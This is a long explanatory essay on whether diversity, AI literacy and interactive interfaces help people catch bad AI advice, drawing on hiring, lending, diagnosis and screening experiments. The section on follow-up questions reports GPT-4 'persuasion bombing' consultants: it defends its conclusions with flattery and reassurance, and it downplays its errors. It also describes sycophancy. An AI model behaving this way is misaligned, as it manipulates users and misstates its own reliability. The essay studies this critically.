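A good test would first have people judge cases alone, to find out which mistakes each person makes. Researchers could then form groups with the same average accuracy, some whose members make the same mistakes and some whose members make different ones. They could give every group the same AI, with planted errors, and count how often overriding it fixed an error and how often it introduced one. Without such a test, the claim that cognitive diversity is essential for questioning AI rests mostly on theory and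 on studies of related questions.

It should also account for the drawbacks of diverse groups. They need time to meet and to explain things that similar people take for granted. Procter & Gamble executives told the researchers that the quality of innovation work could suffer because it was hard to get both functions into a meeting and because of the cultural divide between them. Disagreement can also damage relationships, as the low ratings of teammates in the devil's advocate experiment suggest.

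A group can accept these drawbacks and still gain nothing if its members defer to whoever is most confident or senior. In Henderson, Hart's warning didn't sway the charge nurse, although the two were already diverse enough. A third person with another perspective would have helped only if willing to back Hart.

Bringing in a second person only when there are signs of an error can limit the costs. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking another physician for an opinion when the first one disagrees with a group of AI models or isn't confident. In their data, physicians and models agreed less often when both were wrong than they did overall, so disagreement would be a useful warning. The first physician has to make a diagnosis before seeing the models' diagnoses, because otherwise they may adopt the models' mistake and nobody would call the second physician.

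## Whether ethical literacy changes what people do with AI advice

An AI recommendation can be accurate and still be unfair. For example, a bank's scoring system may correctly predict that people from one district repay their loans less often, and a loan officer who checks only whether the prediction is accurate will find no reason to question it. Ethical literacy is supposed to help people notice this kind of unfairness, but it will change their decisions only if they also act on what they notice.

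### Three abilities that often go by one name

Technical AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work and where they tend to fail. A recruiter with this knowledge understands that a model trained on past hiring decisions can reproduce the prejudices behind them. A recruiter who also knows ethical principles understands that race should not decide who gets an interview. But a recruiter can know both and still approve a shortlist that leaves out two Black applicants who are as qualified as the two White applicants on it. To object, the recruiter has to notice the problem in that shortlist, which requires comparing the excluded applicants with the selected ones without being asked to.

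Schools rarely teach the technical and ethical sides of AI together. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) cites a review of 133 activities for teaching machine learning, of which only about 3% covered the same algorithm from both a technical and a societal perspective. Pupils can therefore learn how a decision tree sorts cases and, separately, that algorithms can discriminate, without checking a decision tree for discrimination.

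Researchers usually measure AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale (AILS), which Wang, Rau and Yuan introduced in 2022, has 12 items, three of them on ethics. In one, people rate how much they agree that they always comply with ethical principles when using AI products. The Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS), by Carolus and colleagues (2023), also has ethics items. In one of these, people rate how well they can weigh the consequences for society of using AI.

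Neither item requires people to examine an AI output and identify what is wrong with it. A recruiter who has never noticed a biased shortlist can honestly claim to always comply with ethical principles. Another who has just learned how many biased shortlists went unnoticed might give a lower rating, despite being more likely to catch the next one. People also know which answer makes them look good, and may choose it for that reason.

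A better test would show people a mixture of fair and unfair outputs and count both the problems they find and their false alarms. Suppose two recruiters each review ten biased shortlists and ten fair ones. One objects to eight of the biased shortlists and seven of the fair ones, while the other objects to six biased shortlists and one fair one. The first catches more bias but also objects to most of the fair shortlists, so the second is much better at telling the two kinds apart.

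Research on literacy mostly concerns general attitudes to AI. *Sceptical by design* (Blasco-Arcas and Lee, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tully and colleagues in which consumers with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI. Haritz and colleagues likewise report that literacy tends to reduce trust in systems whose workings people can't see, although people rely on AI more when they see practical value in it. Neither result shows whether literate people are better at recognising advice they should reject.

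### What knowledge workers think they need

Passlack, Hammerschmidt and Posegga (2025), in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, interviewed 28 people between March 2023 and September 2024 about what allows knowledge workers to use AI responsibly. The interviewees were human resources staff, managers, AI developers, educators and researchers, and people who sell AI products.

The interviewees talked more about character than about expertise. When Passlack and colleagues sorted the abilities the interviewees mentioned, 58% of the entries were personal dispositions, such as patience, moral values and a "healthy skepticism", while 26% were knowledge and 11% were skills. In a separate count of related kinds of literacy, 45% of the entries concerned ethics and 27% concerned data. These percentages measure how often a subject came up in interviews about responsible use, not how important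 it is.

The interviewees disagreed about whether people can learn the right dispositions. Some managers thought moral intuition could hardly be taught and preferred to hire for it. Others thought it developed as people worked with AI and discussed their mistakes. If the first group is right, a company would do better to choose its reviewers carefully than to train everyone.

They also disagreed about what people should learn first. Some thought developers need a grounding in ethics before they build anything, because they have to deal with ethical problems in the design. Others thought people can't recognise an ethical problem until they understand roughly how the system works. One salesperson gave the example of credit scores, which once used perhaps six categories and now easily use 80 or 90 characteristics. A loan officer who relies on such a score should agree with its criteria, which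 requires knowing what they are.

People can understand how an AI system works and still not object to its recommendations. Passlack and colleagues describe an AI specialist who knows exactly how a recruitment system weighs applications and recognises that it disadvantages some groups, but who may still accept this for the sake of efficiency. A lesson on algorithmic bias would add little, because the specialist has already noticed the problem.

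Passlack and colleagues recommend matching people's responsibilities to their abilities, which they call "role-ability fit". For example, a company shouldn't hold a recruiter responsible for the fairness of a system whose criteria the recruiter has never seen. The researchers don't expect everyone to have every ability, because developers, managers and subject experts can share the work. The advice is sensible, but they based it on what people said about using AI responsibly and did not observe them doing it.

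### Professionals who knew the AI discriminated

The European Commission's research centre and a Spanish university tested whether people resist a bias they know about. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs.

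The applicants were real people who had already done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums or repaid more money.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men and, somewhat less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic.

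The professionals followed the generic AI as much as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely, choosing an applicant whose grade was two points higher only about 55% of the time, but this was enough to change the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI treated men and women about equally, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

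The professionals had stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences influenced their choices whichever AI they used. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI to favour applicants they already preferred. But the preferences had just as much influence when the professionals had no AI, so the fair AI neither reduced nor increased their influence. Some researchers had feared an increase, because a biased person could use the fair AI's grades as a neutral baseline and adjust them more precisely.

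Some professionals with the generic AI may have noticed the discrimination, seen that fairness conflicted with accuracy, and chosen to earn more. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. The generic AI was also more accurate, classifying about 91% or 92% of applicants correctly compared with 85% for the fair one, although the researchers had no separate set of applicants to confirm these figures on.

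The follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment suggest that something similar happens at work. Participants put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override AI, which implies that a general commitment to fairness had not been enough for them to decide what to do in a particular case.

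Such conflicts can also make the usual measures of reliance misleading. Suppose the generic AI correctly predicts, based partly on gender, that a man will do more sums than a woman, and a professional chooses the woman to avoid discriminating. This choice would lower the professional's RAIR score, which rises when people accept correct advice. To assess ethical overrides, researchers have to decide in advance what a fair result would be, for example that men and women with the same education and interview score are chosen equally often. They can then check whether the overrides bring decisions closer to that result.

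### A biased shortlist of equally good candidates

In their 2025 hiring experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues removed the conflict between fairness and accuracy by making the main candidates equally qualified. They analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each person chose candidates for four jobs, either all well paid, such as nurse practitioner, or all badly paid, such as housekeeper.

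Each job had five candidates. Two were White, two were from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and one was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to take two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could see which group the person favoured.

Participants had no AI advice for the first job. For the others, a simulated AI recommended candidates, and its degree of racial bias varied. The moderate bias came from tests of real language models, which favoured White candidates, and the researchers also tested the reverse bias. In the severe version, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs.

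| AI advice | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| No White candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little. The results for badly paid jobs were similar. One HR professional had told Passlack and colleagues that AI made recruiters more objective, because they focused less on applicants' photos and more on their qualifications. In this experiment, however, people treated the groups about equally until they saw biased advice.

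Participants had little time to choose between equally good candidates, so it was reasonable to use the AI's recommendation to break the tie. They would probably have followed it less if it had recommended visibly weaker candidates. But a bias that only affects choices between equally good candidates is also very hard to notice, because each choice is defensible on its own.

An employer who counts the results of many AI shortlists can find a bias that even an attentive, ethically literate recruiter would miss. Suppose an AI's shortlists favour White candidates 74% of the time. A recruiter who sees four shortlists will typically find that three favour White candidates. A system that favoured them half the time, at random, would produce at least three out of four about 31% of the time, so the recruiter has little reason to suspect bias. Over 40 shortlists, the biased system would favour White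 candidates about 30 times, and the random system would have only about a one in a thousand chance of doing so at least that often.

Wilson and colleagues also studied the effect of taking an implicit association test, a bias test that measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status. Companies use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Half of the participants took the test before choosing candidates and the other half afterwards.

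Those who took it first made choices that went against stereotypes about 13 percentage points more often. They favoured more Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs and fewer Asian candidates for low-paid ones. The evidence for this is weak because, although the effect of task order differed significantly between well-paid and low-paid jobs, none of the individual comparisons was significant.

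Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that the test helped people resist a biased AI. The effect depended on the type of job, and the researchers report no significant evidence that the test changed how closely people followed the recommendations. A choice that goes against a stereotype also isn't always fairer. If recruiters become less willing to choose Asian candidates for housekeeping jobs, an equally qualified Asian applicant who wants such a job has less chance of getting one.

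People's opinions of the AI poorly predicted their choices. When it recommended no White candidates for well-paid jobs, even participants who rated its advice as poor became about 45 points less likely to favour White candidates. Familiarity with AI in hiring didn't help predict people's choices either, but the researchers asked only whether participants had heard or read about it. A proper test of AI literacy might give a different result.

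### Sharing a decision or sharing the reasons

In a personal dilemma, there may be no overlooked candidate or wrong statistic to show that an AI's advice is flawed. Ethical literacy then includes asking why the AI recommends something, because it can support a decision a person likes but for reasons that person would reject. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied how people choose between advisers that agree with their decisions and advisers that share their reasons.

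In one study, 121 people in the United States and Britain answered a questionnaire about their values. Their answers were used to work out which option their values favoured in each of eight everyday dilemmas. They then read advice from three chatbots on each dilemma and chose which chatbot they would rather ask.

In one dilemma, the person could go to their friend Maya's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. For someone who valued caring for others more than achievement, the first chatbot recommended the party because going would show they cared. The second also recommended the party, but because it would strengthen their reputation. The third recommended staying home, on the grounds that caring for Maya also means keeping up the friendship without overextending oneself.

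Participants chose the third kind of chatbot, which agreed with their reasons but not their decision, 40% of the time. They chose the one that agreed with both 31% of the time and the one that agreed only with the decision 29% of the time. This suggests that people may welcome a challenge if it appeals to their own values. The third chatbot's approach also seems a promising way to encourage reframing, because it keeps the value of caring for a friend but changes what that value requires.

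Another explanation is that the third chatbot agreed with what some participants would have done anyway. The researchers inferred the decision from the questionnaire and never asked participants what they would do, so the third chatbot would have agreed completely with a caring person who already planned to stay at home. The study also recorded which adviser people preferred, so it can't show whether the advice made anyone reconsider.

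Participants then considered using the same chatbots for new tasks, such as apologising to someone or screening job candidates. The preference for the third chatbot disappeared. Participants refused all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult a chatbot, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them.

People with stronger priorities among their values were more cautious about some of these uses. The third of participants with the strongest priorities chose no chatbot in 41% of their choices about drafting, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest.

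Yet when participants let a chatbot act for them, they chose almost evenly among the three. Greater responsibility for the AI made people more reluctant to use it, but not more selective about which one they used. That may be because they had to choose without seeing how each chatbot would handle the new task.

### Whether training improves judgement or only raises suspicion

Training could likewise make people warier of AI without helping them recognise bad advice. In an early experiment from 2022, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin gave some participants a tutorial on machine learning before they made decisions with a model's help. They varied whether the tutorial was interactive and whether it covered that model. Some cases differed from the model's training data, which made its advice less reliable.

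The right kind of tutorial reduced over-reliance in unfamiliar cases, but mainly among people who were already good at the task. This makes sense because learning that a model may be wrong is most useful to someone who can find a better answer.

Physicians should therefore be good candidates for such training. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of how trained physicians respond to faulty AI advice, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians worked in Pakistan and had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

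The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, alongside their usual resources. Half had access to the original recommendations, and the other half to versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted the AI.

| | Advice without planted errors | Errors planted in three of six cases |
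|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

Faulty advice still misled the physicians despite their training. After statistical adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The effect on the faulty cases was probably about twice as large, because both groups received the same advice on the other three cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the first-choice diagnosis was right in roughly 62% of the cases with planted errors, compared with 90.5% when the advice was sound.

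The trial can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of correct advice. A physician who ignored GPT-4o completely could have scored lower than the group given correct advice without being misled. Shaw and Nave's first chatbot experiment did include a group without AI, and almost two thirds of the gap between people given correct advice and people given wrong advice came from the benefit of correct advice.

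*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation here, because all 60 physicians in the trial had received AI training too.

A trial of training itself would need to give trained and untrained people a mix of right and wrong advice. If the trained group simply followed less of both kinds of advice, the course would only have made them more suspicious.

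Training in ethics would likewise need to include fair recommendations as well as discriminatory ones. Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment came closest to this, although they gave people information about the AI instead of training them. The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as much as the fair one, so the information did not make them more selective. The results also don't show that it made them more suspicious.

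General warnings that AI can be wrong have had mixed results, and more detailed teaching may do better. Haritz and colleagues want schools to make calibrated trust an explicit goal. In their example, pupils sort cards of animals by hand, draw the sorting rules as a decision tree and then program it. They also change the cards or rules to see what happens. Someone who has watched a model go wrong after its data changed should know better where to look for errors. The argument is plausible, but it rests on theories of learning and reviews of teaching, not on a test of how pupils later use AI advice.

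### The duty to provide AI literacy

The European Union legislated on AI literacy before much of this evidence existed. Article 4 of its AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to do what they could to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Companies had to consider their staff's knowledge and experience, the setting in which the AI would be used, and the people it would affect. Article 14 separately covers human oversight of high-risk systems.

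In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relieving companies of this duty and having the Commission and national governments encourage them to train their staff instead. The wider proposal became a law, the Digital Omnibus, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Whether a company still has a binding duty depends on the amended wording of Article 4, so guides to the original version are no longer safe to rely on.

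The Act's definition of AI literacy, which Haritz and colleagues quote, covers the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. A company could teach all of this without checking whether its staff make different decisions afterwards. The professionals who used the discriminatory AI in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment knew about the possible harm, because the researchers had told them before they chose.

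## What users can ask of the system

Loan officers who know that an AI discriminates still don't know whether it did so against the applicant they are assessing. If they could change "female" to "male" on the application, they would see whether gender affected the score. Interactive interfaces, the last of the four proposed conditions, should help people question AI in this way. They range from tools for changing a few numbers to chatbots that will answer any question.

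### One loan application

Suppose Marta, a freelance illustrator, applies for a loan, and the bank's scoring system recommends rejecting her. Her loan officer is Ada, who trusts the system equally for everyone, although it often misjudges people with irregular incomes. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the system uses only two facts:

$$\text{score} = 50 + 2 \times \text{years as a customer} - 5 \times \text{months without income in the past year}$$

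The system recommends a loan at 55 points or more. Marta has been a customer for six years and her record shows three months without income, so she scores 50 + 12 − 15 = 47. The interface determines what Ada can find out.

| What Ada can do | What she finds out | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Read the recommendation | The system would reject Marta | Why |
| Read a written explanation | Three months without income counted against Marta | How much difference they made |
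| Change the inputs | With one such month instead of three, Marta would score 57 and get the loan | Whether the three months are correct |
| Compare past cases | How often similar borrowers repaid | Whether Marta differs from them in ways the records omit |
| Ask follow-up questions | Anything the system can work out from its model or records | Whether it worked out the answer or made it up |

Designers call a tool for changing the inputs a what-if tool. It is more precise than the written explanation because it shows Ada that two months without income would still mean rejection (52 points), but one month would not. She can't use it to check whether Marta really went three months without income. To check that, she opens Marta's bank statements and finds that a client paid for three months' work in a single transfer in April. The system had calculated the score correctly from a misleading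 input. When Ada changes the input to zero months, the score rises to 62 and the system recommends the loan.

Past cases give Ada evidence about borrowers as well as the model. If 15 of 20 freelancers with similar gaps repaid, she might reasonably think the penalty for those gaps is too harsh. But the applicants most like Marta may be missing from these records because the bank rejected them.

Follow-up questions are the most flexible option, but their answers are the hardest to judge. If Ada types "Would one month have been acceptable?", a well-built assistant reruns the scoring model and reports 57 points. A language model with no access to the scoring model can only write a plausible reply, and the two replies may look the same to her.

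Who the tool is for also matters. *Tell me more* (2024) describes a chatbot that explains a loan decision to people playing the applicant and lets them choose which questions it answers. Applicants mostly want to know what they would have to change to get the loan, whereas an officer needs to know whether the recommendation is right.

### What written reasons add to a verdict

Most systems that explain their recommendations offer a fixed text. MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, tested such texts in 2024 when it screened proposals for a health challenge. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes the field experiment, in which 228 people made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals. Of these people, 72 were staff, reviewers or other affiliates of the programme, and the rest were students or recent graduates.

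The researchers randomly assigned each person to two of three conditions. In one, people had no AI. In another, they saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail the proposal on each of five criteria, and in the third they also saw its written reasons. Three criteria were objective, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage. The other two were subjective, such as whether the proposal was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. The table shows how often people's decisions matched GPT-4's in each condition, including the one without AI.

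| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

GPT-4's verdict alone produced most of the effect. Adding written reasons increased agreement mainly when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective criteria, a verdict that people without AI usually disagreed with. Overall, GPT-4 influenced the experts about as much as everyone else.

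This pattern makes sense if people use reasons as a substitute for checking. A paragraph about whether a prototype exists adds little, because a screener can look that up. Screeners rely more on a well-written argument when they judge whether a proposal deserves a reviewer's time, which nobody can look up. In a later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues traced the agreement to how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent across the criteria. But the same model wrote all the reasons, so their consistency was weak evidence that they were right.

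The researchers also recorded mouse clicks for most participants. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on objective criteria and gave its reasons, participants who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. They may have read more closely and found a mistake, or disagreed from the start and looked for support for their view.

The versions of the study differ on whether the extra agreement led to better choices. In the first, external judges rated the proposals chosen by people with bare verdicts above those chosen by people without AI or people with written reasons. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI did better than the group without it. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the latest revision only bare verdicts improved decisions, while written reasons led people to correct fewer of the AI's mistakes and reject more proposals that an expert panel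 would have advanced. (Wright calls all 228 evaluators experienced, but most weren't.) In all three versions, written reasons brought no improvement over bare verdicts.

"Better" here means closer to the opinion of other judges, which is a debatable standard for new ideas. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) instead used questions with known answers. They asked 320 people to predict whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

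People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but accuracy was about the same in all four groups, even though participants learned the right answer after every case. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down but didn't increase agreement more than neutral ones did.

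Explanations can also make people reject advice. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender instead of features relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

A fixed explanation is more likely to help when checking it takes less work than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment where an AI summarised a passage and then explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's decision. "Three months without income" is easier to check than "overall financial profile suggests elevated risk", because Ada can compare it with a bank statement in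 a minute or two. The vaguer explanation would leave her to assess the whole application again.

### Showing where the advice comes from

A system that combines several kinds of information could show the result from each. The bank's system might assess Marta's statements and her business plan separately, and Ada could see that one pointed to a loan and the other to a rejection. Seeing such conflicts ought to help her identify which applications need a closer look.

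Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested the idea with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model had assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. Everyone saw the combined assessment. Some also saw written explanations, the two single-source assessments, or both.

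| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Combined verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Combined and separate verdicts, all explained | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

From the first row to the last, the share of right advice that people followed rose by about ten points, and the share of wrong advice by about nine. Agreeing with the AI more often made them more accurate because it was right about 75% of the cars. Agreeing every time would have made them more accurate still. Across all the conditions, they overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and only about a third of those overrides corrected a mistake. If the AI had been less accurate than the people using it, the same display could have made their decisions worse.

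The separate verdicts changed behaviour only when they agreed with each other. In those cases, showing them led people to follow correct advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but to correct fewer of the AI's errors (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts from the photographs and specifications conflicted, people behaved almost exactly as if they couldn't see the conflict.

Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no reason to trust the AI more. People may have treated the verdicts as independent opinions, although one model produced both.

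The same design makes the result about disagreement less discouraging. Disagreement wasn't a sign of error in this experiment, so people were right to ignore it. They also never learned which prices they had judged correctly, so they couldn't have found out whether disagreement predicted error. In a real system, conflicting sources may well signal a higher risk of error, and the experiment can't show whether people would then pay attention to the conflict.

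Mishra and colleagues suggest displaying the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what the conflict means for reliability. Ada would find it hard to use a message that said only "the two assessments disagree". It would help her more to read that the system had been right in only half of past cases with such a disagreement, provided the bank had tracked those results.

### Letting people explore

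Interactive tools let Ada change something and see what happens, which she can't do with a fixed explanation. In an early experiment, published in 2019, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues had 199 people use different interfaces to understand a university admissions algorithm. Interactive explanations improved people's understanding more than showing them the algorithm's inner workings did, but took them longer. Neither the interface nor how well people understood the algorithm affected their trust in its decisions.

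People can also understand an algorithm better without making better decisions with it. In 2021, Han Liu, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan tested interactive explanations in three prediction tasks, including predicting whether defendants would reoffend. People found the AI's help more useful when they could interact with it, but their decisions improved little if at all. The researchers warned that interactive explanations could reinforce people's biases. This is plausible because users choose what to test. If Ada already thinks freelancers are bad borrowers, she might lengthen the gap in Marta's income, see the score fall and take that as confirmation, without asking whether the gap was real.

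*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested a conversational interface for explainable AI (XAI) on loan applications. Participants read a profile with 11 features and decided whether the applicant was creditworthy before seeing the AI's advice. In the conversational version, they could then pick questions from a menu, such as how a particular feature generally affects creditworthiness or which steps led to this prediction. The system answered with charts and short descriptions. Another group had a dashboard of explanations instead.

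People who used the conversational version understood the system better and trusted it more than people who used the dashboard. But both groups clearly over-relied on it, and a version that used a language model to converse more freely made this worse. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling of understanding something better than one does.

So an interface can help users understand and trust a system without helping them judge when to rely on it. In the loan example, Ada could memorize the scoring formula and predict every recommendation correctly, but the formula contains nothing about a client who pays late. She may even give the applicant less attention if she spends her time exploring the model. Mishra and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw how a model reached its predictions could be less likely to notice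 its large errors, apparently because they focused on the model rather than the case.

Interaction seems to help more when users can correct the system. Mishra and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Jack Furby and colleagues with a model that identifies concepts people can understand and bases its prediction on them. In the loan case, "unstable income" might be such a concept. Showing people the concepts made them agree with the model more without making them more accurate. Their agreement depended on how well the model performed only when they could change the concepts. If Ada can replace "unstable income" with "late payment", she adds something the system lacked, which she can't do by asking it to elaborate.

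Users also have to want explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who could consult an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these were framed as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests that they preferred not to know about discrimination that might oblige them to give up money.

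In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. A bank could therefore give its officers an excellent what-if tool that few of them open. Some might not see its value, and others might avoid it because they understand what it could reveal.

### When the system has an answer for everything

Users can question an AI most freely by arguing with it, but this creates a problem when the AI is a capable language model. Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports that many of the consultants tried to check the model's suggestions by asking for clarification, questioning its reasons or pointing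 out inconsistencies.

GPT-4 usually responded by defending its recommendation. It first produced more figures to support it. If the consultant kept pushing, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of arguments, reassurance and claims to credibility. In some replies, it admitted an error but presented it as minor. Kellogg and colleagues call this pattern of responses "persuasion bombing".

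Downes, a critic of the study, points out that the consultants used the 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models may respond differently. Downes also doubts that the business case had a correct answer. If it didn't, it may have been reasonable for GPT-4 to defend its recommendations when questioned. The study counted persuasive replies, which doesn't show how many consultants changed their minds because of them, or whether their decisions got worse.

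The underlying problem doesn't depend on GPT-4's manners, though. Like fluency, a persuasive defence is a poor cue if the system can produce it whether or not it is right. Bayes' rule shows how little Ada learns from one:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{reply})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{reply})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

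The bank's system is right about 40% of applicants with irregular incomes, so before Ada questions its recommendation on Marta, the odds that it is right are 40 to 60. Suppose a chatbot attached to the system defends 95% of the system's right recommendations and 90% of its wrong ones. If Ada challenges the recommendation and the chatbot defends it, the odds become 40/60 × 95/90, or about 0.70. The chance that the recommendation is right rises only from 40% to 41%, however good the defence sounds. Ten more rounds of argument would probably add little, because all the replies come from the same source.

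Suppose that bank statements confirm the recorded income gaps in 90% of the cases where the recommendation is right and in 20% of those where it is wrong. Marta's statements don't confirm the gaps, so the chance that the system is right falls to about 8%. If they had, it would have risen to 75%. Ada learns far more from checking one document than from the whole conversation, because what she finds there depends on Marta's income and not on the chatbot's skill with words.

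Language models also tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or telling them what they seem to want to hear. If the chatbot withdraws its recommendation whenever Ada objects, she learns as little as she did when it defended the recommendation. She could think she had caught an error when she had only expressed an opinion.

People who have already made up their minds can also use an AI's fluent answers to support their views. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) notes that an AI has no stake in a company's past decisions and will report complaints about a favourite product as readily as praise. But the AI's polished summaries are easy to quote selectively, and the paper found no direct research on whether they make companies interpret market feedback more honestly or just help them rationalise what they already think.

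Follow-up questions are still worth asking if they lead to something a person can verify. In the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Léonard Boussioux, who worked on the MIT Solve experiment, recommends asking the right follow-up questions and verifying the AI's answers. Asking "Are you sure?" would give Ada nothing to check, but she could ask which months the system counted as having no income and which account it looked at.

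Kellogg and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat and asking the model for neutral, academic answers. Neutral wording may make a wrong answer less persuasive, but it doesn't make the error easier to recognise, and Marusich and colleagues' neutral explanations increased reliance too. Kellogg and colleagues also suggest using "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output. A judge agent that reads only the first system's argument may accept it as readily as Ada did, but one with access to Marta's bank statements could detect the transfer in April.

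Ada doesn't have time to check every applicant's records, but the what-if tool can help her choose which ones to check. Marta needed only two of her three months recorded as without income to be wrong to reach 55 points, so her statements were worth checking. An applicant with the same six years as a customer but ten months without income would score 12, and nine of those months would have to be wrong to change the recommendation.

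This method catches only faulty inputs. If the five-point penalty is too harsh for freelancers, the system would turn away people who would have repaid, even if every income record were accurate. Ada couldn't discover that from any one application or any answer the system gave her. The bank would have to lend to some of these people and see whether they repaid.

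## What the system can ask of users

Ada discovered the late payment because she chose to open Marta's bank statements. If she had accepted the rejection, neither the what-if tool nor the chatbot would have stopped her. The bank could design the interface so that she has to think before accepting a recommendation. This would take time on every application, including the many the system gets right, so it would have to prevent enough mistakes to be worth that time.

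### Deciding before the advice appears

In the strictest design, Ada enters her own decision before the system's recommendation appears, and can then change her mind. She can compare the recommendation with her own answer, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. Milder designs delay the recommendation or hide it until she clicks a button.

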